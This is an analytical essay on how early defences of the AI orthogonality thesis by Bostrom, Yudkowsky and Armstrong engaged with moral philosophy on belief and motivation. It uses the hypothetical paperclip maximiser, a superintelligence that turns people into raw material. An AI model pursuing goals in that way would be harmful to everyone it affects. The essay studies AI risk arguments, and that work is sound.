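# How early defences of the orthogonality thesis used or set aside moral philosophy

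## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and why does moral philosophy bear on it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Its standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the thesis because, if it is true, nobody can conclude that a machine will be kind just because it is very intelligent.

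Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only basic aim is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. There is no limit on how intelligent this machine can be, and people matter to it only if they help or hinder its aim or can be used as raw material. He also gave the example of a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality, which he glossed as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Calling an agent intelligent in this sense does not imply that its ends are good. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, the philosopher John Danaher (2014) illustrated this with a person who wants above all to count blades of grass. He observed that philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational. Economists tend to ask only whether his preferences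 are well ordered and whether he acts on them. Bostrom's view is closer to the economists', except that he also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The paperclip maximiser may well want money, factories and electricity, but only because they help it make paperclips.

"Could in principle" is the part of the wording that matters most for what follows. Bostrom was claiming that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible. He added in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine the goal one had in mind. He also allowed some exceptions. A very dim system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. "More or less" covers cases like these. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*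 (Müller and Cannon, 2021), which criticises how others use the thesis, also takes this phrase to allow for paradoxical goals and not for ethical limits. That reading must be right, because a thesis that allowed for ethical limits would no longer conflict with the view that great intelligence brings goodness.

Because the thesis concerns what is possible, evidence of a mere tendency cannot refute it. Even if clever people were kinder on average, or nearly every machine ever built were benign, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would still be possible. An opponent has to show that such an agent could not exist. Moral philosophy is an obvious place to look for an argument that strong, because some philosophers have held that knowledge of right and wrong necessarily motivates anyone who has it. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, pointed out that Bostrom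 offered no formal argument for the thesis and instead defended it against objections. If so, much of the case for it depends on how good his replies are, which is another reason to look to moral philosophy for objections.

### The motivating-belief objection

Bostrom described the main objection in a single sentence: enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs, and those beliefs might necessarily produce certain motives. Danaher named it the motivating-belief objection and set it out in numbered steps. He did not give the strength of the moral motive a step of its own, and took it up only when he weighed Bostrom's replies. It deserves one, because a motive can be real and still lose. With that change, and with the paperclip maximiser as the target, the objection has four premises:

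1. There are moral truths, and one of them is that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Knowing a moral truth necessarily motivates the knower, at least somewhat, to act on it.
4. That motive outweighs the agent's other motives.

It follows that no sufficiently intelligent agent could behave as a paperclip maximiser does. Danaher made the second half of premise 1 a separate step, and he conceded that the moral truth might conceivably be that everything is permitted, in which case knowing that truth would restrain nobody.

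The conclusion needs all four premises. Without premise 1, there are no moral truths for the machine to discover. Without premise 2, the truths exist, but the machine studies subjects such as metallurgy and logistics and never learns them. Without premise 3, it learns that killing people for their iron is wrong, but this knowledge gives it no motivation to stop. If only premise 4 fails, it has some motivation to spare people, but too little to stop it from killing them.

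If even a faint moral motive counts as a final goal, the first three premises rule out a superintelligent agent that cares only about paperclips, even without premise 4. This is only a small problem for a defender of the orthogonality thesis. An agent that wants paperclips above all else, and whose slight regret about the people is always outweighed, still has more or less the goal that Bostrom described, and the people are no better off.

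Someone who believes in moral truth can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis by keeping premise 1 and rejecting any of the other three. Discussions of the subject often miss this. A LessWrong post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, tried to estimate the number from a survey of philosophers. It counted philosophers as opponents of the thesis if they believed both in moral truths and in a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation, which amounts to premises 1 and 3. Commenters replied that moral truths might exist but be undiscoverable, and that an AI might not bring its values into line with them, since people do not always do so.

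Of the four premises, premise 4 has the least support among philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motives ordinarily override other motives. J. L. Mackie, who did not believe in objective values, attributed this view to Plato, whose philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good overrides every contrary inclination. Replacing the kings with a superintelligent machine gives almost the whole motivating-belief objection.

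Danaher judged premise 4 more favourably. He thought that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives one a decisive reason to act. But someone can have a decisive reason to act without an overwhelming motive, as when people see clearly what they ought to do and still don't do it. An objector could answer that such lapses are human defects that a superintelligence might not have. Of the causes of failure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, this answer has some force against weakness of will, but less against a lasting motivational makeup that defeats the pull of moral facts. A paperclip maximiser has such a makeup, and on Bostrom's definition it need not be any less intelligent for that.

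### What the premises assume

Premise 1 is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, "it is wrong to turn people into paperclips" would remain true even if every mind approved of doing so. Realism by itself implies nothing about motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to think realists must expect moral facts to motivate everyone who grasps them, whatever that person's psychology.

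Premise 3 conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because a desire is always needed. (The theory is named after David Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held it.) Believing that an antibiotic cures a certain infection does not lead someone to take it unless she also thinks she has the infection and wants to be rid of it. If moral beliefs work the same way, the machine's belief that killing is wrong will affect its conduct only if it already wants to avoid doing wrong, and nothing in its goal gives it that desire. Bostrom drew support from the Humean theory while denying that the orthogonality thesis depends on it. The theory is perhaps still the dominant view, though a number of prominent philosophers reject it. Both realists and anti-realists have held it.

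The dispute about moral judgement closest to premise 3 is between motivational internalism and motivational externalism. Internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Bromwich (2013) stresses the word "necessarily", which means that the motive accompanies the judgement every time. Externalists deny this. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that, for an externalist, a moral judgement motivates only if the agent happens to have some relevant desire.

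The test case is the amoralist, a person who makes sincere moral judgements but is not moved by them at all. The abstract of *Motivação moral* (2022) makes clear that denying internalism means holding that an amoralist is possible. The externalist therefore does not have to show that amoralists are common. Bromwich mentions psychopaths and depressives when discussing amoralists. A paperclip maximiser that had mastered all of ethics and kept making paperclips anyway would be another, purer case.

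Internalists can reply that such a machine does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong, however well it predicts what people will call wrong. This protects premise 3 but makes premise 2 harder to defend. If sincere moral judgement takes more than accurate prediction and good planning, then intelligence in Bostrom's sense may never deliver it. Bostrom himself suggested that an agent could have faultless instrumental rationality and still lack some faculty that a full grasp of moral facts requires. The objection therefore needs an account of moral knowledge on which a clever machine is bound to acquire that knowledge and, having acquired it, is bound to care. Support for either claim is not hard to find, but it is difficult to get both from one account.

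### The other internalism

David Sobel has complained that almost every philosophical debate now seems to produce a position called internalism. Two different positions with that name come up constantly in arguments about orthogonality. One is the British philosopher Bernard Williams's reasons internalism: a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to it. "Reason" here means a consideration that counts in favour of acting, whether or not it ever moves anyone. *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) gives the example of justice. On Williams's view, the fact that justice requires something gives me no reason to do it unless I want to be just.

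Motivational internalism holds that if the paperclip maximiser sincerely judges that it ought to spare people, it will be at least somewhat motivated to spare them. Reasons internalism is about what an agent has reason to do, whatever it judges. If no sound deliberation could lead the paperclip maximiser from its love of paperclips to sparing people for their own sake, then it has no reason to spare them for their own sake, and it makes no mistake about its reasons if it doesn't. Motivational internalism therefore supplies the third premise of the motivating-belief objection, while reasons internalism, which is Williams's view, tends to help the defender of orthogonality. A person may consistently hold both views or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) treats the two as quite different issues.

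Even reasons internalism supports the orthogonality thesis only in some versions. Some philosophers hold both that reasons depend on motives and that all agents would want the same things if they had full information and had resolved their conflicting desires. On that version, the paperclip maximiser might have the same reasons as everyone else. Saying that a writer "relies on internalism" is therefore almost uninformative without specifying which kind of internalism and which version of it.

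### Three writers and their readers

The early defences of the thesis differ in date, and even more in the kind of publication they appeared in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the design of safe AI, published his posts on morality and minds on a blog in the summer of 2008, often continuing from the previous day's post. In the central post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) did not use the word "orthogonality", but he attacked the hope that any sufficiently advanced mind must arrive at the right morality unaided. He named a science-fiction novelist and his own younger self among those who had held some form of this hope.

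Bostrom's paper, which quotes Yudkowsky, appeared in May 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal with a special interest in AI. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, started from Bostrom's formulation and defended a narrower thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), published in *Analysis and Metaphysics*. In a note at the head of an earlier draft, posted on LessWrong, Armstrong described the paper as "targeted mainly at philosophers, not at AI programmers". He wrote that it would succeed if it forced people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality to give positive arguments for that view instead of assuming it.

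These differences affect how much we can infer from a missing citation. Blog posts usually have few references, and a blogger arguing with novelists and hobbyists has little need to cite the academic debate about amoralists, so his silence is weak evidence that he did not know of it. Journal articles are expected to relate their claims to the existing literature, though a short paper on two large theses has limited room to do so. The expectation is strongest for Armstrong, who wrote for philosophers and asked the other side for its arguments, some of which had been in print for decades. He knew of the literature on moral realism and said he would not address it. He also cited Danaher's 2012 post in a footnote, as an example of online criticism, so he had at least encountered the motivating-belief objection under that name.

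A writer's argument can support the orthogonality thesis only if it survives the literature on moral philosophy, whether or not he cited that literature. Citation is a matter of scholarship and perhaps of credit. Yudkowsky's post contains no reference to work on moral motivation, but it could still contain an argument that defeats motivational internalism. Bostrom's footnote to three recent defenders of the Humean theory shows that he knew where to find defences of it, but not that the theory is true. It is a mistake to conclude that an argument is naive because it has no references, as critics sometimes do, or that it is new because it is convincing, as some admirers do.

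This report classes a defender's treatment of each objection in one of four ways. A defender has *answered* an objection if their argument addresses the strongest version published by then. They have *restated* a reply if they put it in new words without adding to what was already in print, though the reply may still be sound. They have *set aside* the objection if they openly declined to discuss it, and *missed* it if they show no sign of having noticed it. An objection counts as missed only if it was available when the defender wrote, so a 2012 paper can't have missed an objection that first appeared in 2021, even though that objection may defeat its argument.

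## What had philosophers already argued about moral belief and motivation?

Whether Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Armstrong missed an objection depends on what had been published when he wrote. By the summer of 2008, philosophers had been debating whether a belief can move anyone to act for more than 250 years, and especially actively since 1970. Much of this work bears on the third premise of the motivating-belief objection, that knowing a moral truth necessarily motivates the knower. Some of it also shows that the quickest ways of rejecting that premise don't defeat the objection.

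### Hume and direction of fit

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, by which he meant roughly what philosophers now call a desire or an emotion. He observed that arithmetic moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will clear a debt. Similarly, someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect will not start to care after learning that they are connected. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason only directs it. Hume then argued that only an opposite impulse can hold an impulse back. Because reason has no impulse of its own, he concluded that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

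He also argued that passions cannot be true or false. Anger represents nothing, just as being thirsty or over five foot tall represents nothing. For Hume, a state conflicts with reason only if it misrepresents how things are, so a passion cannot. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work, but the fault then lies in the judgement. It is therefore not "contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. This is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, with "reason" in place of "intelligence". By Hume's standard, a machine that destroyed the world to make paperclips would make no error of reason, provided it had its facts right.

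Hume anticipated the objection that people often feel reason pulling against desire. He answered that some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are calm. They can direct a person's conduct while producing hardly any emotion, so people mistake them for reason. He may well be right, but this answer makes his view hard to test by introspection, because he can always say that a calm desire moved the person without their noticing it.

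A philosopher can accept Hume's claim about what moves people but reject his claim about what reason can criticise. They can agree that nobody acts without a desire and still hold that some desires are irrational, or that reason requires desires the agent does not yet have. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the Humean theory of motivation, takes this position.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the theory its best-known modern argument. He began from the idea that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit", meaning that a belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it. As Bromwich explains, Smith explained the metaphor by how each state responds to a perception that things are otherwise. A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose that belief when she opens the door and sees none. If she wants there to be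 milk in the fridge, the same sight leaves her desire in place and disposes her to buy some.

The argument is that a motivating reason, the psychological state that explains why someone acted, involves having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and any such state is a desire. So every motivating reason includes a desire, and a belief alone cannot motivate someone to act.

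An opponent can suggest that some states have both directions of fit, so that a moral conviction might be both a belief and a desire. Smith replied that such a state would be incoherent, because one perception would have to make it both disappear and persist. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a good objection to this reply. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. The belief and the desire have different contents, so different perceptions bear on them, and a single state could respond to both. Smith can then argue only from economy, on the grounds that such states explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires do not. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, Pettit (1987) replied in the same year that Smith had neither identified the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour.

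Economy is a reason to doubt that human minds contain such states, but it does not prove that no mind could. A defender of the orthogonality thesis hardly needs that proof. The Humean theory is much stronger than the thesis requires, because one possible mind that has the moral belief without the desire would be enough.

### Nagel and McDowell on beliefs that move people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that everyone who acts on purpose wants something, but denied that this supports the Humean view. Some desires, such as hunger, simply arise. People have other desires because they have seen a reason to do something, and saying that they "want" to do it then means only that the reason has moved them. Nagel took prudence as his model. Suppose a woman knows that she will need to speak Italian next year. That future need gives her a reason to start learning now,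 even though she may feel no present desire to satisfy her future self's desires. On Nagel's account, she can act on this reason because she sees the present as one time among others and her later self as equally real.

Nagel extended this from other times to other people. He argued that someone who sees himself as one person among others, all equally real, must take their reasons into account when deciding what to do, and that refusing to do so is a practical form of solipsism. Smith groups the book with Kant's ethics as a theory that bases morality on rationality.

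The paperclip maximiser causes trouble for Nagel when he extends his argument from prudence to other people's reasons. Such a machine would be prudent, since it would plan centuries ahead. It would also accurately see itself as one agent among many, each with its own reasons, yet it would not treat those reasons as reasons for itself. Nagel holds that this is a failure of reason, but the comparison with prudence doesn't establish it. His argument is better at showing how a desire can follow from recognising a reason than at showing that every intelligent agent must recognise the same reasons.

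John McDowell argued against a different opponent, Foot, in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). A hypothetical imperative is an instruction that applies only to people with a certain aim, as "take the early train" applies to someone who wants to arrive by nine. Foot had observed in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" that even philosophers who reject most of Kant agree with him that moral judgements are not hypothetical imperatives. She argued that these philosophers were wrong, and compared moral people to volunteers who have joined together to fight for liberty and truth.

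McDowell replied that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough to explain what she does. For example, she notices that a guest is shy and that a joke has hurt him, and she changes the subject. One can add that she wanted to spare his feelings, but on McDowell's view that desire is not a separate ingredient in the explanation. He thinks a bystander who lets the joke continue sees the situation differently, rather than merely lacking her desire. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends this position and explores McDowell's further idea that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. To a virtuous person, the fun of a cruel joke doesn't count as a reason at all, not even an outweighed one.

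If moral knowledge works that way, McDowell has supplied the third premise of the motivating-belief objection and the contested fourth, that the moral motive outweighs the others. He has not supplied the second, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have the knowledge. McDowell thought people learn to see situations this way through a moral upbringing, and he did not think that someone who never learned must be irrational. A machine could therefore reason faultlessly about iron ore and human psychology and never acquire the virtuous person's outlook, so McDowell's view is a much bigger problem for Hume than for Bostrom.

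### Smith's trilemma

In *The Moral Problem* (1994) Smith organised the whole dispute around three claims that are each plausible and seem inconsistent together. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them, in substance, as follows:

1. A judgement that it is right for me to do something expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges it right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
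3. Motivation requires a desire together with a belief about means, and beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so that no belief guarantees a desire.

If moral judgements are beliefs, and no belief guarantees a desire, it is hard to see how a moral judgement could bring a motive with it. Smith sorts the standard theories by which of three claims they reject: that moral judgements are beliefs, that they are necessarily linked to motivation, and the Humean claim that no belief guarantees a desire. A. J. Ayer rejected the first, a position known as non-cognitivism. Foot rejected the second. McDowell rejected the third, and Smith (1989) had earlier grouped Mark Platts with him.

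If Ayer is right, there are no moral facts for a superintelligent machine to discover. On Foot's view, the machine could discover moral facts and still act as it did before, while on McDowell's, discovering them would motivate it, provided it was able to discover them.

Smith himself kept all three claims. He separated motivating reasons, which explain an action, from normative reasons, which justify it. He proposed that judging an act right means believing that we would all want it done in those circumstances if we were fully rational. This is a belief about a fact, which is consistent with the first claim. Suppose I believe that I would want to help a stranger if I were fully rational, but I have no desire to help. My belief and desires then don't fit together, and rationality requires me to gain the desire or give up the belief. So a rational person who judges helping right will want to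 help, which preserves the second claim. When she does help, a desire distinct from her belief moves her, as the Humean theory requires.

This proposal shows that the orthogonality thesis does not follow from the Humean theory. Smith accepted that no belief moves anyone without a desire, but he still held that reason can require a desire the agent lacks. Bostrom cited later Humeans, including David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu, but someone who agreed with Smith could accept everything they said about motivation and still expect fully rational agents to want the same things.

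Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, was an early critic of the proposal. He rejected the assumption that what we have reason to do is what we would desire if fully rational, and argued that Smith had failed to defend his claim that anyone unmoved by her own moral belief is practically irrational. Bromwich raises the general worry that if a theory links belief to motivation only "other things being equal", motivation also depends on something outside the belief, and it is no longer clear that the belief does the motivating. In Smith's theory, motivation also depends on a tendency to bring one's desires into line with one's beliefs about what is desirable, which prediction and planning do not obviously supply.

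### Would rational agents converge?

Smith's analysis depends especially on the word "all". If fully rational agents would end up wanting different things, then on his analysis nothing is right or wrong, because the belief that they would all agree is false. Smith acknowledged this in 1994, but he thought there was reason for optimism and hoped that further moral argument would justify it.

James Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, denied that there was any such reason. The Daleks, villains of the television series *Doctor Who*, care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek. Lenman described them as brilliant logicians and fantastic chess players who pursue these ends with great foresight. He wrote that we disagree with them about what ought to be done and have no reason to expect that any amount of clear thinking would bring the two sides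 together. The paper, published in a philosophy journal nine years before Yudkowsky's posts, used a highly intelligent agent with a monstrous final goal to argue against a leading account of moral reasons.

A rationalist may object that Lenman has merely declared his Daleks rational. Lenman's answer was that if "rational" requires little more than consistency, reason alone is very unlikely to lead a Dalek to morality. If it requires enough more that reason does lead there, the extra requirement probably assumes morality from the start, and "rational" has come to mean something like "well brought up". This argument doesn't rule out a middle course, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found one. Lenman added that a rationalist who expects humans and Daleks to agree in the end cannot guarantee that the Daleks will lose the argument. He also quoted Simon Blackburn, who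 in 1984 had called the hope of proving wicked people unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy".

Smith has since given up the argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that the convergence had to include every possible being whose desires survive rational criticism. If only actual people converged, their agreement would be a lucky accident and the moral facts would vary from one possible world to another. He imagines two excellent philosophers, one utilitarian and one contractualist, who each examine the other's premises carefully and reject them. We could tell which of them reasons ideally only if we already knew what is worth desiring, which the convergence was meant to establish. Smith calls this attempt to vindicate morality a failure and now argues from the nature of agency instead.

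In 1994 Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. This claim had to cover every possible agent, including a superintelligent paperclip maximiser with fully rational desires. It therefore contradicts a strong orthogonality thesis, one about ideal rationality as well as planning skill. Smith retracted the claim too late to help anyone writing between 2008 and 2013, but Lenman's objection to it, which used the Daleks as an example, was available throughout that period.

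### Reasons without motives

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) contains the argument from queerness. Mackie argued that if objective values existed, they would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. He concluded that there are no such values, and that ordinary moral claims are all false because they presuppose them. This position is called error theory.

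Smith finds Mackie's remarks about the queerness of moral properties "murky at best" and separates two ideas in them. Sometimes Mackie seems to mean that recognising a moral property would by itself motivate whoever recognised it, which cannot happen if the Humean theory is true. Elsewhere he seems to mean that moral facts would give every rational agent reasons, whatever she wanted. On this reading, there are no such reasons because no argument could bring an arbitrary rational agent to acquire a desire she lacked. Either idea suits a defender of the orthogonality thesis, and the claim about arguments is close to what Yudkowsky wrote three decades later. But a defender who adopts Mackie's position has to give up moral truth, and a realist can avoid the whole argument by denying that moral facts would motivate people or give them reasons in these ways.

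Bernard Williams's "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) is the source of reasons internalism, the view that a person's reasons depend on her existing motives. Williams counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, along with desires in the narrow sense, and he counted vividly imagining an outcome as part of sound deliberation. Even such deliberation would not motivate Owen Wingrave to join the army. Wingrave is Williams's example, taken from a Henry James story, and his family insists that he has a reason to join although he hates everything about military life.

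Williams argued that a reason must at least be able to explain why someone acts on it. Owen's supposed reason could explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and that belief moved him. The belief would presumably be that he would want to enlist if he deliberated properly. If sound deliberation from his present motives could lead him to that desire, the reason was already internal; otherwise, the belief is false. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, counts Williams's paper among the most influential in ethics, but finds the argument that readers usually take from it "perplexingly weak" and thinks they have all misunderstood it.

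One weakness is that Williams's test depends on what counts as deliberating properly. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, made this objection to both Hume and Williams. She distinguished doubt about whether pure reason gives any guidance on how to act (content scepticism) from doubt about whether it could motivate anyone (motivational scepticism), and argued that the second always rests on the first. She agreed that reasons must be capable of motivating people, but only in so far as those people are rational. Someone who wants to keep her teeth and knows that she must see a dentist might stay at home out of fear, but nobody would conclude that she had no reason to go. If there were a moral principle that reason requires everyone to follow, people who understood it and were unmoved would likewise show only that they were not fully rational. Every rational agent would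 be capable of being moved by the principle, so it would pass Williams's test.

Korsgaard's point means that the orthogonality thesis can't be defended just by describing a mind that understands a moral argument and ignores it. Such a mind refutes the claim that reason leads to morality only if it is rational, and her opponent has to explain why it counts as rational. Korsgaard presented her point as conditional. Even if nothing prevents pure reason from guiding action, it doesn't follow that reason does guide action, much less that it forbids turning people into paperclips.

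### The amoralist and the externalist

Williams and Korsgaard disagreed about reasons. David Brink addressed the narrower question of whether sincere moral judgement must motivate, as motivational internalism holds. His main example was the amoralist, who grants that an act is wrong but asks why he should care. In "Externalist Moral Realism" (1986), and at greater length in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), Brink took this person's question, "Why should I be moral?", seriously. If internalism is true, nobody can be in the amoralist's position, so there is no one to answer. Brink thought this dismissed the sceptic's challenge far too easily.

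R. M. Hare had held that people like this use moral words in inverted commas, meaning by "wrong" only what others call wrong. Brink answered that we can conceive of someone who regards certain demands as truly moral, not just conventionally so, and who remains unmoved. Such a person might think conventional morality badly mistaken, work out a better theory, and be just as indifferent to it.

Smith had two replies in *The Moral Problem*. He compared the amoralist with a person blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably with the help of a device, but who arguably still lacks colour concepts. He also pointed out that when a good person becomes convinced that she should vote for a different party, she normally comes to want to vote for it. Smith thought an externalist has to explain this new desire by a standing desire to do whatever is right. That would make the good person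 a moral fetishist, who cares about rightness as such when she should care directly about her friends or about justice.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999), defended externalism with a case about ordinary people. Patrick could help a victim of political persecution with almost no sacrifice. Virginia, who has taken real risks for such a person, tells him that he is morally obliged to help. Patrick agrees with her, says he can't be bothered, and later shows no regret. He may be insincere, he may misunderstand the word "obliged", or he may mean what he said and not care. Svavarsdóttir argued that an internalist rules out the last explanation in advance and so needs an argument for doing so. She also denied that a desire to be moral is a fetish. Such a desire can lead a person to care about other things for their own sake, much as a wish to be a good parent can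 grow into an interest in what one's child loves.

The charge of fetishism doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser anyway. Smith's evidence was that motives reliably follow judgements in *good* people, and nobody supposes that the machine is good. The comparison with colour is a more serious objection, but it means that the second premise needs defending, since a blind person can't gain sight by learning physics.

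Brink was a moral realist, and externalism helped him defend that view. If moral facts need not motivate the people who know them, they lose much of the strangeness that Mackie objected to. Externalist realists therefore help the case for the orthogonality thesis, because they reject the third premise of the motivating-belief objection but accept the first. By 2008, Brink's argument had been in print for more than twenty years, and a defender of the thesis could have used it without casting doubt on moral truth.

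### How philosophers divided

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020, in the PhilPapers surveys. "What Do Philosophers Believe?" (2014) reports the results for 2009, when they invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments and 931 replied. Of those who replied, 56.4% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 34.9% favoured internalism, 29.8% favoured externalism, and 35.3% gave some other answer, which included being undecided or not knowing the issue well enough. In 2020 they drew on a wider population, and 1,785 of 7,685 philosophers replied. About 62% favoured realism and 26% anti-realism, while internalism and externalism had roughly 40% each.

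Neither side could therefore claim a consensus on moral motivation. The realist majority doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis either, since some realists, such as Brink, deny that moral judgement necessarily motivates. The question also grouped internalists who think moral judgement always motivates with those who, like Smith, think it motivates only rational people. The surveys had no question on whether great intelligence would bring moral knowledge.

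### Six objections

By 2008, philosophers had made arguments that could support five objections to the orthogonality thesis, and a sixth that concerns only Yudkowsky's account of moral language.

1. *Moral beliefs motivate unaided.* McDowell gave this its most developed form. Citing Hume does not answer him, because Hume's picture of the mind is what he rejects. An answer has to show that a highly intelligent agent could lack the kind of moral knowledge he describes, or have it and remain unmoved.

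2. *Reason can require new desires even if belief alone does not motivate.* Nagel and Smith argued for versions of this, and Derek Parfit for a related view about reasons. The Humean theory of motivation leaves Smith's version untouched. Lenman's dilemma about the meaning of "rational" does not.

3. *Claims about rational agents are not refuted by irrational minds.* Here the opponent is Korsgaard. Describing a mind that hears a moral argument and shrugs is no reply to her, unless the defender also explains why that mind is rational, or why its irrationality would not make it any less capable.

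4. *Agency itself commits an agent to morality.* Alan Gewirth argued for this in 1978, and philosophers now called constitutivists have developed the idea since. Their claim covers anything that acts for ends, so a paperclip maximiser cannot escape it just by having unusual ends.

5. *General intelligence includes grasp of moral reasons.* If a system is good at every kind of thinking, ethics ought to be one of the things it thinks about well. In 2008 this objection existed mostly in pieces, such as McDowell's view that seeing what a situation demands is a cognitive achievement, and it would be unfair to hold the early writers to versions that came later.

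6. *People can disagree fundamentally while sharing one moral concept.* Yudkowsky tied the meaning of "right" to a particular set of human values, which suggests that a creature with very different values would not be talking about rightness at all. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had attacked theories of that general type in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Lenman, too, insisted that we really do disagree with a proud collector of scalps about what should be done, even if no reasoning could ever settle the matter.

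## What does "no universally compelling arguments" prove, and whom was it aimed at?

Yudkowsky began his attack on the idea of a morality that every mind must accept in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a blog post from June 2008. The post is listed second of 38 in the *Metaethics Sequence*, his index to his posts on morality from that summer. He claimed that for any argument, however convincing we find it, at least one possible mind would not be convinced. He gave two reasons, one based on the number of possible minds and one on physics, and then tried to explain why people find the conclusion hard to accept.

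### Counting minds

The day before, Yudkowsky had warned his readers against generalising about all possible minds. He now considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim that all these minds share some property has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has it has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that no argument is accepted by every mind.

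This step assumes that each mind has some chance of rejecting a given argument, independently of how the others respond. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 minds. If each has a 0.01 probability of rejecting the argument, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.99 to the power of 1,024, or about 0.00003. With a trillion bits, the probability would be far smaller, even if each mind had only a one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting the argument.

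Now suppose that all 1,024 minds evaluate arguments with the same component, which has a 0.01 probability of rejecting the argument in question. The expected number of rejections is still about ten, but the minds now accept or reject the argument together, so the probability that they all accept it is 0.99. If being rational guarantees acceptance, the probability that all the rational minds accept it is 1, even if there are two to the power of a trillion of them.

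So we can't conclude anything from the number of minds until we know how their responses are related and which minds we are counting. Some claims about every trillion-bit mind are plainly true, even though they have as many "chances to be false" as any other claim about all of them. For example, two trillion bits are enough to specify any one of these minds.

The count does put the burden of proof on anyone who generalises about all minds, which is useful against people who have never imagined a mind unlike their own. But Smith and Korsgaard had proposed grounds on which reason might require certain desires or principles of every rational agent, and such grounds would hold however many agents there were. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that the count is a crude argument. His *Orthogonality Thesis*, written for the reference website Arbital, repeats it with a million bits and calls it "exceptionally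 generic", since it would work equally well for any property of a mind, though it still describes the argument as weighty.

### The little grey man

Yudkowsky's second argument relies on physical causation, not probabilities. When a mind accepts an argument, something physical happens in the system it runs on. He imagined a transistor that outputs +3 volts at that moment. We could build a nearly identical system in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts, so that the system does not assent. This breaks no law of physics, because we built the man into the system. For an argument to convince every possible mind, something would have to stop him. Yudkowsky pictured a little blue woman, whom nobody had built into the system, appearing from nowhere and strangling him. He concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it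 is a property of minds".

This is a better argument than the count. It starts from any mind that accepts an argument and shows how to build one that doesn't, so it doesn't matter whether different minds' responses are related. It also better addresses the people Yudkowsky was criticising, who thought that no *sufficiently advanced* mind could resist the right moral argument. The count shows only that some possible mind would dissent, and that mind might be very stupid, whereas we could install the grey man in even the most advanced mind.

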